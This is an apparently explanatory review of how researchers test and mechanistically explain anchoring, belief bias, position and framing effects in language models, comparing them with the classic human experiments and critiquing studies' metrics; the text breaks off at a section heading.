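# Mechanistic Explanations of Human-Like Cognitive Biases in Language Models

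## Human-like biases and what it means to explain one mechanistically

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm, such as logic, probability or indifference to irrelevant detail. Psychologists described many of these biases in people decades before anyone built a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Language models show several of the same biases. Researchers have been trying to find out why by testing the models as psychologists test people, and by measuring and altering what happens inside the networks.

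The simplest case is anchoring, the shift of a numerical estimate towards a number mentioned beforehand, even an irrelevant one. Suppose a prompt states that a random number generator has produced 65, asks whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations is higher or lower than that, and then asks for a best estimate. A second prompt is identical except that the number is 10. Because the numbers are random, the two estimates should agree. If the estimate is reliably higher after 65, the model shows anchoring. A third prompt with no number can serve as a matched control, which is identical to the test prompt except that the experimenter has removed or neutralised the biasing element.

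Language models do shift in this way. But comparing prompts shows only that the number affected the answer, which could happen in many ways. The network might blend 65 with a figure it learned in training. It might have become more likely to output any numeral that begins with a 6. Or it might be continuing the text as a person would, and so anchoring as people do.

### Four experiments on people

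The anchoring prompt above copies an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, after spinning a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Each person first judged whether the true value was higher or lower than the wheel's number, then moved up or down from it to an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10, and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. They did not report the number of participants with these medians, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

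Tversky and Kahneman also showed that people can supply the anchor themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order; the right answer is 40,320. Their explanation was that people multiply the first few terms, start from the result and adjust too little.

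Belief bias, also called the content effect, is the tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, separated validity from believability using syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. For example, if no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because the cheap ones cannot be. If instead no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are, the same conclusion does not follow, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette. The conclusion is equally believable in both cases, so a reasoner who judges by believability will accept both arguments. Changing the conclusion to "some cigarettes are not addictive" gives the unbelievable versions.

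In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates judged four arguments each. Each argument was embedded in a short passage written like a news article, and the students were told to assume that everything in the passage was true. The later experiments tested 64 and 32 students. The table shows the percentage of conclusions the students accepted as following from the premises.

| Experiment by Evans and colleagues | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
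|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Second (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Third (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

Logic clearly influenced the students, who accepted more valid conclusions than invalid ones. Their beliefs also influenced them, and more strongly when the argument was invalid. This difference was statistically significant in the first two experiments and fell just short of significance in the third, for which Evans and colleagues had rewritten the instructions to stress that the conclusion must follow from the passage alone.

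The study of position effects, the influence of an item's position in the input, goes back to research on memory. In 1962 Bennet Murdock found that people who see a list of words are more likely to remember the first and last ones (obituary, The Globe and Mail, 2022). He tested 103 introductory psychology students, according to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*. In this kind of test, called free recall, people see the words one at a time and then recall as many as they can in any order. The serial position curve plots the chance of recalling a word against its place in the list. It starts high, falls over the first three or four words, stays flat through the middle and rises in an S-shape towards the end. The advantage of the first words is called primacy, and that of the last words recency.

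This result transfers to language models less cleanly than the other three human results. Murdock's students had to recall the words from memory. A language model has the whole prompt available at every step, so if it neglects the middle of a long document, ordinary forgetting can't be the reason.

The last of the four is the framing effect, a change in choice when the same options are described in different but equivalent words. In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. Of 152 respondents, 72 percent preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 respondents saw the same outcomes described as deaths. They could choose 400 certain deaths,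 or a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of them chose the certain option. All four options have an expected 200 survivors. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Some human biases are firmer standards of comparison than others. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, point out that many well-known biases depend heavily on context and experimental design. For example, base-rate neglect is the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging how likely it is, but several studies have found the opposite. In their reading of the literature, content effects have been much more consistent.

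### How a transformer turns a prompt into an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A number such as 65 may be one token or two, depending on the model. The network then turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

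The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every component in every layer reads from it and adds its own output back:

stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It assigns weights, which sum to one, to the current position and all earlier ones, then copies a weighted mixture of the information at those positions to the current position. The MLP, the feed-forward component of a layer, transforms the information at each token position separately. So if 65 appears near the start of a prompt and the model must answer at the end, the number can influence the answer only through attention heads, though MLPs may process it before and after it is moved.

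At the last position the network converts the final residual stream into a logit for every token in its vocabulary, that is, a score for each possible next token. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

The odds between two candidate answers depend only on the difference between their logits. A difference of 1 makes one answer about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Researchers often measure bias by this difference, for instance as the logit of "valid" minus the logit of "invalid", because it can change well before the model's answer does. Since the components add their outputs to the residual stream, researchers can also estimate how much each one contributed to the difference. The estimate is approximate because the network rescales the stream before computing the logits.

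The behaviour of all these components depends on weights, which are numbers learned during training. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in a huge body of text. This produces a base model. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions, using examples of good responses and often ratings of its answers, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Comparing the two versions is one way to learn at which stage a bias appeared.

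### Reading and altering the network

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations, the values its components produce while processing a prompt. For example, a researcher might collect the residual stream at the last token for thousands of prompts and fit a linear probe that predicts the anchor from it. If the probe works on new prompts, the residual stream at that token contains information about the anchor. The network may not use that information, which is the standard objection to drawing conclusions from probes alone.

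Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on the prompt with 65 and on the prompt with 10, then repeats the first run while replacing one internal activation, such as the output of a single attention head at the last position, with its value from the second run. If the estimate drops towards the one the model gave after 10, that head carries part of the anchor's influence. Patching each component in turn shows which ones carry the effect, and finer methods do the same for individual connections between components.

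Knockout is a cruder method, in which the researcher replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many prompts and checks whether the bias weakens. The bias can weaken even if the component isn't specific to it. For example, deleting something the model needs for reading numbers would also remove anchoring. Later layers may also compensate for the loss, which makes an important component look unnecessary.

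Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to shift its output in a chosen way. A common method is to subtract the average activation on matched controls from the average on prompts that show the bias, then add or subtract a multiple of the difference while the model runs. If subtracting the vector reduces the bias, the direction gives some control over it. This doesn't show that the unsteered model relies on that direction, because a strong enough push can change an answer by a route the model never normally takes.

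### Three questions inside the word "mechanism"

Researchers who report the mechanism of a bias may have found different kinds of things. In the case of anchoring, they may have found which attention heads and layers carry the anchor's effect. They may have found what the network computes, for example that it forms its own estimate and then averages it with the anchor. Or they may have found why training produced a network that does this.

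Cognitive scientists have a framework for such distinctions, which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. Marr's computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers their physical realisation. Location belongs to the implementation level, and the averaging rule to the algorithmic level. The question of origin fits less neatly, but much of it falls under the computational level because, as Ku and colleagues argue, one can reason there from the objective that training optimises, which people do understand. Marr's own example was a cash register, whose total should not depend on the order in which items are entered.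 The same requirement would describe the norm that position effects violate.

Knowing where a bias arises in a network, how it is computed, or how training produced it only loosely constrains the answers to the other two questions. For example, the same few attention heads could carry an anchor that the network averages with its estimate or one that it copies digit by digit, and patching whole heads would give the same result in both cases. Even a complete account of the averaging would not show whether the network learned it from anchored human judgements in its training text or from ordinary prose, where a nearby number is usually a good clue. Patching and knockout are good at locating a bias, and probes help identify the computation when interventions support their results. The most direct evidence about origin comes from changing the training and checking whether the bias changes too.

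### Four rival explanations

A human-like bias in a language model may come from a heuristic learned from human text, the architecture, an output prior, or the answer format. More than one of these may contribute, and a single test can easily mix their effects.

Models could learn the bias from human text in two ways. They may reproduce biased judgements that people wrote down, or they may pick up a shortcut that works well in ordinary text, where believable conclusions are mostly right, and misapply it to logic puzzles. The second could happen even if the writers were unbiased. Lampinen and colleagues raise something close to it when they ask whether content effects might emerge from simple learning on naturalistic data. They gave people and models the same new syllogisms and found that accuracy on individual items was correlated between the two, even within the same condition. That is closer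 agreement than a shared average, although items that are harder to parse would produce it too. Resemblance is weak evidence of a shared cause. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4's probability judgements break the rules of probability in much the same pattern as people's, but that pattern doesn't show how the model acquired the bias.

The architecture could mainly explain position effects. A token can draw only on the tokens before it, so early tokens feed into far more of the computation than late ones, and most transformers also encode each token's position. Either feature could favour certain positions whatever the training text contains. If so, the preference should appear in networks with random weights, or in networks whose training data gave position no importance. Belief bias could hardly arise this way, since nothing in an untrained network makes a claim about cigarettes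 believable.

An output prior is how probable an answer is for the model before it takes the particular question into account, and its effects can be large. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time if it was 29. Ku and colleagues write that this is presumably because 30 is more common in natural text. On a simple cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the solution was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable string of words. A preference for common numbers is not a human heuristic for counting, but it can look like anchoring if the anchor is a common number. Similarly, a preference for the word "valid" inflates the acceptance of both believable and unbelievable conclusions. A matched control removes much of this effect, because a preference that is the same under both prompts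 cancels in the comparison.

The format of a test can also create an apparent bias, through the labels on the options, their order, or a demand for a one-word reply. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the content of their syllogisms with nonsense words, both people and models leaned slightly towards answering "valid". Believability cannot explain this, so the lean must come from the word "valid", the phrasing of the question, or something else in the task. Ku and colleagues treat this as the old distinction between competence and performance, in which a wrong answer may reflect the phrasing of the query or the method of evaluation rather than a lack of the underlying ability.

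Psychologists faced the same problem. In the first two experiments by Evans and colleagues, the word "some" applied to the same term in the premises and the conclusion whenever the argument was valid, and never when it was invalid. Students who only matched words would have looked sensitive to logic. The third experiment therefore added syllogisms in which word matching could not work, and the students did just as well on them.

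## Behavioural experiments: measuring bias in language models

Researchers measure the difference between a model's answers to each test prompt and its matched control, then summarise the differences across many pairs as a single number. The choice of summary statistic can change which models look biased.

### From two prompts to a score

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave 20 models 30,000 pairs of prompts covering 30 biases. They wrote the prompts as templates, and GPT-4o filled the gaps to suit 200 management decisions. In the anchoring template, the model plays a manager who must choose how much of a resource to allocate, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Both prompts in a pair ask for this choice, but the treatment prompt first asks an extra question, such as "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this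 purpose?" (quoted in Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*).

Malberg and colleagues turn each pair of answers into a score between -1 and 1:

score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / the larger of the two distances

Here a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the control and the treatment, y₁ and y₂ are reference values, and k is +1 or -1 to allow for the order of the options. Suppose a model chooses 50% in the control and 70% after the question about 74%. If the reference is the anchor, the answers are 24 and 4 points away from it, and the score is (24 − 4)/24 = 0.83. But most of the 30 tests use zero as the reference, which would give the same shift a score of size 20/70 = 0.29. The description of the anchoring test does not specify which reference applies, so we can't assume that a score of 0.4 means the model moved 40% of the way to the anchor.

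The reference also matters for direction. If a model would have chosen 90% and instead chooses 80%, it has moved towards 74, but a score that counts higher allocations as bias would record a move in the opposite direction.

Malberg and colleagues also reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests, because models often favour an option for its place in the list. In one family of tests in *CogBias* (2026), the choice depended on the order of presentation in 30 percent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and 66 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. Averaging over orders keeps a preference for the first option from being mistaken for a preference for low numbers. A low anchoring score still isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement, because a model that always picked the first option would give the same answer to control and treatment and so show no anchoring. The smallest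 model Malberg and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2 1B, had one of the lowest anchoring scores (0.15), but across all the tests it failed to choose any option in 33 percent of cases.

### Anchoring

The 20 models had an average anchoring score of 0.39, compared with 0.00 for a baseline that chose at random. Claude 3 Haiku scored highest, at 0.67, and only WizardLM-2 7B scored below zero, at -0.05. The shift is real, but it may not all be an error. The 74 in a manager's question could reasonably be a hint about what is normal, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune.

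Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested relevant-looking and plainly irrelevant numbers separately. Their dataset, SynAnchors, has 60 questions of the first kind, such as how many fjords there are in Norway. The model first answers whether the number is higher or lower than an anchor such as 2,500, then gives its own estimate. They ran each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and computed an anchoring index:

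A-Index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4, the lower end of the range they cite for people. This threshold is demanding, since Tversky and Kahneman's medians of 25 and 45, after anchors of 10 and 65, give an index of only 0.36.

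The other 40 questions begin with an unrelated statement, such as that a slot machine stopped on 114, and then ask for something like the weight of a pelican. For these questions, the measure was the average relative change from the answer without the statement, with a threshold of 20 percent. The table gives the percentage of questions that passed these tests for seven of the 11 models.

| Model | After a comparison with the anchor | After an unrelated number | All questions |
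|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0 | 61.1 | 60.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 34.2 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 20.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 12.8 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3 | 5.0 | 22.0 |

Both measures discard the sign of the shift, so an estimate that moves away from the anchor can count as anchoring. This matters most for unrelated numbers and small models, whose answers may change erratically when anything precedes the question. Model rankings also depend on the test. GPT-4o was less anchored than GPT-4o-mini here, but Malberg and colleagues gave GPT-4o a higher anchoring score (0.60) than GPT-4o-mini (0.40).

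An earlier experiment found no anchoring. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. They reasoned that anchoring appears only when the answer is uncertain, and that GPT-3 could already answer the standard questions. So they had it estimate the length of random strings of 40 to 60 symbols. The prompt was computer code, and in the simplest version the anchor was the value of an unrelated variable on the line above. Small anchors ranged from 10 to 29 and large anchors from 71 to 90.

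The average estimate was 41.5 after a small anchor and 41.3 after a large one. With two unrelated variables instead of one, the averages were 41.1 and 39.9. In two further versions, the anchor was the stated length of another string, and the effect clearly reversed. The averages were 45.8 and 42.0 with one example string, and 48.9 and 46.3 with two.

The difference between models probably doesn't explain the conflict, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later model from the same developer, scored 0.35 on the management items. Differences between the tasks could explain it. Shaki and colleagues never asked the model to compare the string's length with the anchor, while the management items and most of SynAnchors do ask for a comparison. The training data also contain plenty of code, where an unrelated variable has no bearing on the next line, so the model may have learned to ignore one. The string itself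 was in the prompt, so the model could use it to estimate the length, whereas the number of fjords has to come from stored knowledge. The reversal might have occurred because an example string with its length is useful information, and a model that registered the new string as much shorter than the example might have guessed too low. These explanations are guesses. A direct test would be to ask one model whether a string is longer or shorter than 80 characters before it estimates the length, but none of these studies did so.

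Uncertainty probably matters as well, as Shaki and colleagues assumed, and later work on answer frequency measures it directly.

### Belief bias

Lampinen and colleagues compared people with five models from 2022 and 2023 (Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5) on three tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", where the logical answer contradicts common knowledge. People and models were accurate, and believability had no statistically detectable effect on accuracy. On syllogisms, believability affected people and every model. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 mostly judged arguments by their content, while GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models accepted most valid arguments but also many invalid ones.

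The Wason selection task was the hardest. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but people tend to choose D and 3. The task becomes easier with a familiar rule, such as an age limit for drinking alcohol. Lampinen and colleagues found that realistic rules helped both people and models, although the advantage was only marginally significant in two of the five models. When they made errors, people more often chose the two cards named in the rule, while models more often chose a card to which the rule didn't apply, like the F.

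On the last two tasks, Lampinen and colleagues scored each answer by how much the question raised its probability above a neutral baseline, rather than taking the most probable answer. This corrects for the output prior. Without the correction, several models called every syllogism valid, while the others still showed the content effect.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 newer models. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each by replacing the content with nonsense words, reversing the premises, or both. They measured belief bias as accuracy on congruent items, where validity and believability agree, minus accuracy on incongruent items, where the two conflict. The mean bias across the models was +10.8 percentage points.

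This measure has a flaw. Poddar and colleagues group nonsense conclusions with unbelievable ones. Their totals imply 18 valid and 20 invalid arguments with believable conclusions, against 58 valid and 64 invalid arguments with unbelievable or meaningless ones. A model that called everything invalid would get 64 of the 82 congruent items right but only 20 of the 78 incongruent ones, for an apparent belief bias of +52 points. More generally, a model whose answers did not depend on believability at all would score

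52.4 × (accuracy on invalid arguments − accuracy on valid arguments)

with both accuracies written as fractions. The last column of the table applies this formula to the error rates that Poddar and colleagues report for each model. The gap between the last two columns is the part of the score that does depend on believability.

| Model | Congruent (%) | Incongruent (%) | Difference | Difference expected with no effect of belief |
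|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 | +28.0 | +30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62.0 | 41.2 | +20.8 | +10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6 | 57.7 | +12.9 | +14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0 | 82.5 | +12.5 | +2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | +7.9 | +4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 99.6 | 92.1 | +7.5 | +1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.4 | 97.5 | +1.9 | +1 |
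| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 | +1.4 | +1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 99.2 | +0.9 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 | +0.8 | +1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 75.5 | 83.4 | -7.9 | -10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7 | 75.4 | -13.7 | -25 |

Llama 3.2 3B has by far the highest bias score, but nearly all of it comes from the model accepting only 16 percent of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B shows about 11 points of ordinary belief bias after correcting for how often it accepts arguments. Its uncorrected score suggests the opposite of belief bias, even though it accepted 93 percent of the valid arguments and more than half of the invalid ones, which should have made the score lower still. The result for the four most accurate models is more reliable. They got at least 97 percent right in both conditions, which left hardly any bias to measure on syllogisms this simple.

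### Does reasoning before answering remove the bias?

Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, doesn't reliably remove anchoring. Malberg and colleagues let every model reason freely before choosing an option, and the average score was still 0.39. Reasoning models, which are trained to produce long chains of thought, were the least anchored in SynAnchors. But the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which has no such training, is about two questions in a hundred. The two reasoning models were also very large, and Huang and colleagues did not test either one with its reasoning switched off.

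Their attempts to reduce anchoring in two small models provide a better comparison. They instructed each model to set out its own standard for judging the question before giving a final answer. When the model had first considered a number as a possible answer, the share of anchored questions fell from 38 to 19 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43 to 35 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. When the number was unrelated to the question, the share rose from 29 to 33 percent and from 35 to 50 percent, respectively. Telling the models to think carefully also made their overall results slightly worse. So, at least in these two models, written reasoning can reduce anchoring on a number the model has just considered as a possible answer, but it didn't help with unrelated numbers.

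Huang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the model showed little anchoring. Other considerations could be displacing the anchor, but it could equally be that the model mentions the anchor because it is already affecting the answer.

For belief bias, the two Qwen3-Next models offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the effect of reasoning. The Thinking version had a much higher bias score than the Instruct version (+28.0 against -7.9), but nearly all of this difference comes from how readily each version accepted arguments. The believability of the conclusion made little difference to either. The Thinking version accepted only 43 percent of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones. Rejecting most valid syllogisms is an odd failure for a reasoning model, and the one-word answer format may be partly to blame.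 Poddar and colleagues also added an instruction to think step by step, which did not change accuracy significantly. But the same prompt demanded exactly one word in reply, so a model without built-in reasoning could not write out its reasoning before answering.

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. *CogBias* appeared in April of that year but used three models from 2024.

### Equal scores from different computations

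Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same belief-bias score, +12.5 and +12.9. Flash Lite was about equally accurate on valid and invalid arguments, so most of its score reflects the believability of the conclusions. Llama's score is what a model would get if it ignored believability and called too many arguments invalid. Suppressing the effect of believability should improve Flash Lite but not Llama.

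In that case, a closer look at the answers was enough to tell the two apart, but often it won't be. For example, two hypothetical models could give the same answers to the question about Norwegian fjords through different processes. The first retrieves an estimate of 1,000 from stored knowledge and then moves 40 percent of the way towards the anchor, so it answers 1,600 after an anchor of 2,500 and 800 after an anchor of 500. In the second, the anchor affects the retrieval itself. A large anchor makes the model more likely to retrieve larger figures, and it settles on 1,600 or 800 without forming the estimate of 1,000. Both models have an A-Index of 0.4.

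Further prompts would narrow the possibilities. For example, an absurd anchor of two million should shift the first model's answer much more than the second's, unless the first also discounts implausible anchors. A similar assumption could be added to explain the result of each such test. The two models differ more clearly internally, because only the first has an unanchored estimate somewhere in its activations before the anchor takes effect.

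## Tracing an irrelevant number through the network

The two hypothetical models gave the same answers about Norwegian fjords but would differ inside, so several researchers have tried to trace an anchor's effect through a real network to its answer. Some experiments change only the prompt, and others replace or weaken parts of the network. Depending on the experiment, the anchor seems to act in the early layers, through ten attention heads, or along a large set of connections between components.

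### Dividing an answer's probability among the parts of the prompt

Changing only the prompt can show how much the anchor contributes to each answer, but not where in the network this happens. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) split prompts like the one about African countries into four fields: the scene (a roulette wheel lands on a number), the comparison question, the final question and the anchor. Six small models then scored every percentage from 0% to 100% as a possible answer.

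To divide the credit for an answer among the fields, Valencia-Clavijo borrowed the Shapley value from the theory of cooperative games. It divides a team's payoff among its members. Each member's share is the amount by which the payoff rises when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. Here the members are the fields, and the payoff v(S) is the log-probability of a given answer when the prompt contains only the fields in S:

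φ(anchor) = sum over S of w(S) × [v(S with the anchor) − v(S)]

S runs over the eight combinations of the other three fields. Averaging over the orders in which fields can be added gives a weight w of 1/4 to the empty combination, 1/4 to the complete one and 1/12 to each of the other six. Valencia-Clavijo weighted all eight equally, at 1/8, which makes the result a Banzhaf value, a close relative of the Shapley value. It is labeled as a Banzhaf value in the table of results but called a Shapley value in the main text. Equal weighting halves the weight of the most relevant case, in which the anchor is added to an otherwise complete prompt. A contribution of 0.69 means that the anchor doubles the answer's probability.

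The prompts asked about five groups of countries in the United Nations, such as Asian or French-speaking ones. Each question came with two pairs of anchors, both 55 points apart: 10 and 65, and a pair that varied from 15 and 70 to 35 and 90. Valencia-Clavijo left the original African question out of the overall scores because the models had probably met it in training. The table summarises the published results for the ten remaining pairs of prompts. The expected answer is the average of all answers weighted by their probabilities, and each change is measured from the low anchor to the high one.

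| Model | Average change in expected answer (points) | Range | Pairs in which the anchor's contribution rose | Range of change in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | +24.3 | +11.6 to +35.7 | 9 of 10 | 0.00 to +2.45 |
| Llama-2-7B | +22.4 | -5.9 to +53.3 | 7 of 10 | -0.63 to +1.05 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | +21.4 | +13.2 to +29.2 | 6 of 10 | -0.22 to +0.27 |
| GPT-2 | +10.6 | +3.6 to +13.4 | 7 of 10 | -0.43 to +0.35 |
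| GPT-Neo-125M | +7.4 | +4.3 to +10.6 | 2 of 10 | -0.40 to +0.04 |
| Phi-2 | +5.6 | +1.5 to +12.1 | 9 of 10 | 0.00 to +1.27 |

The expected answer rose in 58 of the 60 pairs, but the attributions were much less stable than this behavioural effect. When GPT-2 estimated the share of French-speaking countries, the anchor's contribution rose by 0.32 between anchors of 10 and 65 but fell by 0.43 between 35 and 90, although the expected answer rose by 12 to 13 points both times. In GPT-Neo-125M, the contribution usually fell, although the answer always rose.

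The definition of the measure probably explains much of this. Valencia-Clavijo averaged the anchor's contribution over all 101 possible answers, which doesn't capture the expected effect of an anchor of 65, making answers near 65 more probable and other answers less so. If the number only made the model more likely to answer with some percentage, its contribution to all 101 answers would rise equally, so the average would rise even though the estimate did not change.

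The significance tests on the models' answers have the same weakness, since they average the change in log-probability over all 101 answers. Llama-2-7B's expected answer rose by 53 points on one question without reaching significance, while a rise of 1.5 points in Phi-2 was significant at the 1 percent level. Valencia-Clavijo also combined both kinds of evidence into a single sensitivity score, which ranks Phi-2 among the three most anchored models and Falcon-RW-1B among the three least, even though Falcon's answers moved almost four times as far as Phi-2's.

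Removing the anchor field also leaves an incomplete sentence, in which the wheel "landed on" nothing. Some of the measured contribution may therefore come from repairing the sentence, a problem that a matched control would avoid.

### Restoring activations one position at a time

Huang and colleagues applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used ten SynAnchors questions on which the model had shown anchoring. Six asked for a comparison with the anchor, and four began with an unrelated number.

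The procedure has three runs. In the clean run the model reads the whole prompt, anchor included, while the researchers store its activations. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors that represent certain tokens as they enter the network, namely the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, except that a single activation, at one token in one layer, gets its clean value back. Huang and colleagues then measured how far the model's prediction of the next token returned to normal:

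recovery = KL(clean, corrupted) − KL(clean, restored)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical. A large recovery means the restored activation carried information the answer depended on.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered in the early layers, but their influence faded before the middle of the network's 32 layers. These tokens did not clearly matter more than the subject of the question, and the model's own earlier reply of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered. Unrelated numbers had a weaker influence than the subject. Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly while the network assembles tokens into words.

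An early peak is weak evidence for that. Once attention heads have copied information about the anchor to other positions, restoring the original position makes little difference. The peak therefore shows when the information left the anchor's position. That information could still alter the estimate many layers later, at the last position. Huang and colleagues did not report results for the last position separately, but averaged it with the other tokens they had not singled out.

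Their measure also counts changes in the answer in either direction. Restoring the activation for "fjords" helps because the model otherwise lacks information about what to estimate. Restoring the activation for 2,500 helps the model return to its original answer, whether or not that answer leaned towards 2,500. If they had patched in activations from a run with an anchor of 500, they could have seen which ones lowered the estimate.

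### Weakening ten attention heads

Price negotiation is a more practical test. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had language models bargain with each other and instructed the seller to exploit anchoring, which here means opening with a high price. 武並 (Takenami), Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減* ("Mechanistic understanding and mitigation of the anchoring effect in LLMs"), then looked for the attention heads that make the buyer vulnerable to anchoring. They presented the work in March 2026 at the annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing, which published it without peer review.

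They suspected that the buyer attends too much to the seller's opening price and too little to its own target. For every head, they computed the average attention from each utterance to the sentence with the opening price, minus the average attention to the sentence with the target. They did this for negotiations with and without a prompt warning the buyer about the seller's tactic. The "anchoring heads" were those for which this difference dropped most with the warning.

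The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers of 40 heads, or 2,560 heads in all. The researchers used 128 scenarios to pick the heads and 64 to decide how many to weaken and by how much. They settled on ten heads and multiplied each one's output weights by 0.01. On the remaining 130 scenarios they measured the buyer's success:

success = (highest acceptable price − agreed price) / (highest acceptable price − target price)

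A buyer who gets the target price scores 1, one who pays the highest acceptable price scores 0, and one who pays more scores below 0.

| Buyer | Ordinary negotiation | Seller uses anchoring | Seller uses anchoring, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | -0.09 | -0.55 | -0.34 |
| Ten random heads weakened | -0.10 | -0.56 | -0.35 |
| Ten anchoring heads weakened | -0.03 | -0.42 | -0.26 |

If the target is 80 and the limit is 100, the improvement from -0.55 to -0.42 lowers the average price from 111 to about 108. Weakening the random heads had no effect, so the selected ones affect the outcome. Scores on two general tests, MMLU for knowledge and MT-Bench for conversation, hardly changed, so the buyer probably did not just become a worse or more erratic model.

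However, the selected heads also improved ordinary negotiations, by 0.06. The gap between ordinary and anchored negotiations, a more direct measure of anchoring, shrank by only about 15 percent, from 0.46 to 0.39. This may understate the effect, because an ordinary seller also opens with a price, so part of the 0.06 could come from reduced anchoring. The figures are too noisy to tell, with scores varying by about 0.6 around each average, and the paper gives no significance test.

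The selection method picks out heads that respond to a warning, and these may not be the heads that carry the anchor's influence. Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not what it copies or how the network uses that. A stricter control would weaken ten heads that attend strongly to the opening price whether or not the buyer gets a warning. The seller's price is also relevant to the buyer, who has to take it into account to bargain at all, so this task has no clear norm for how much influence the price should have.

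### A multiple-choice test with a matched control

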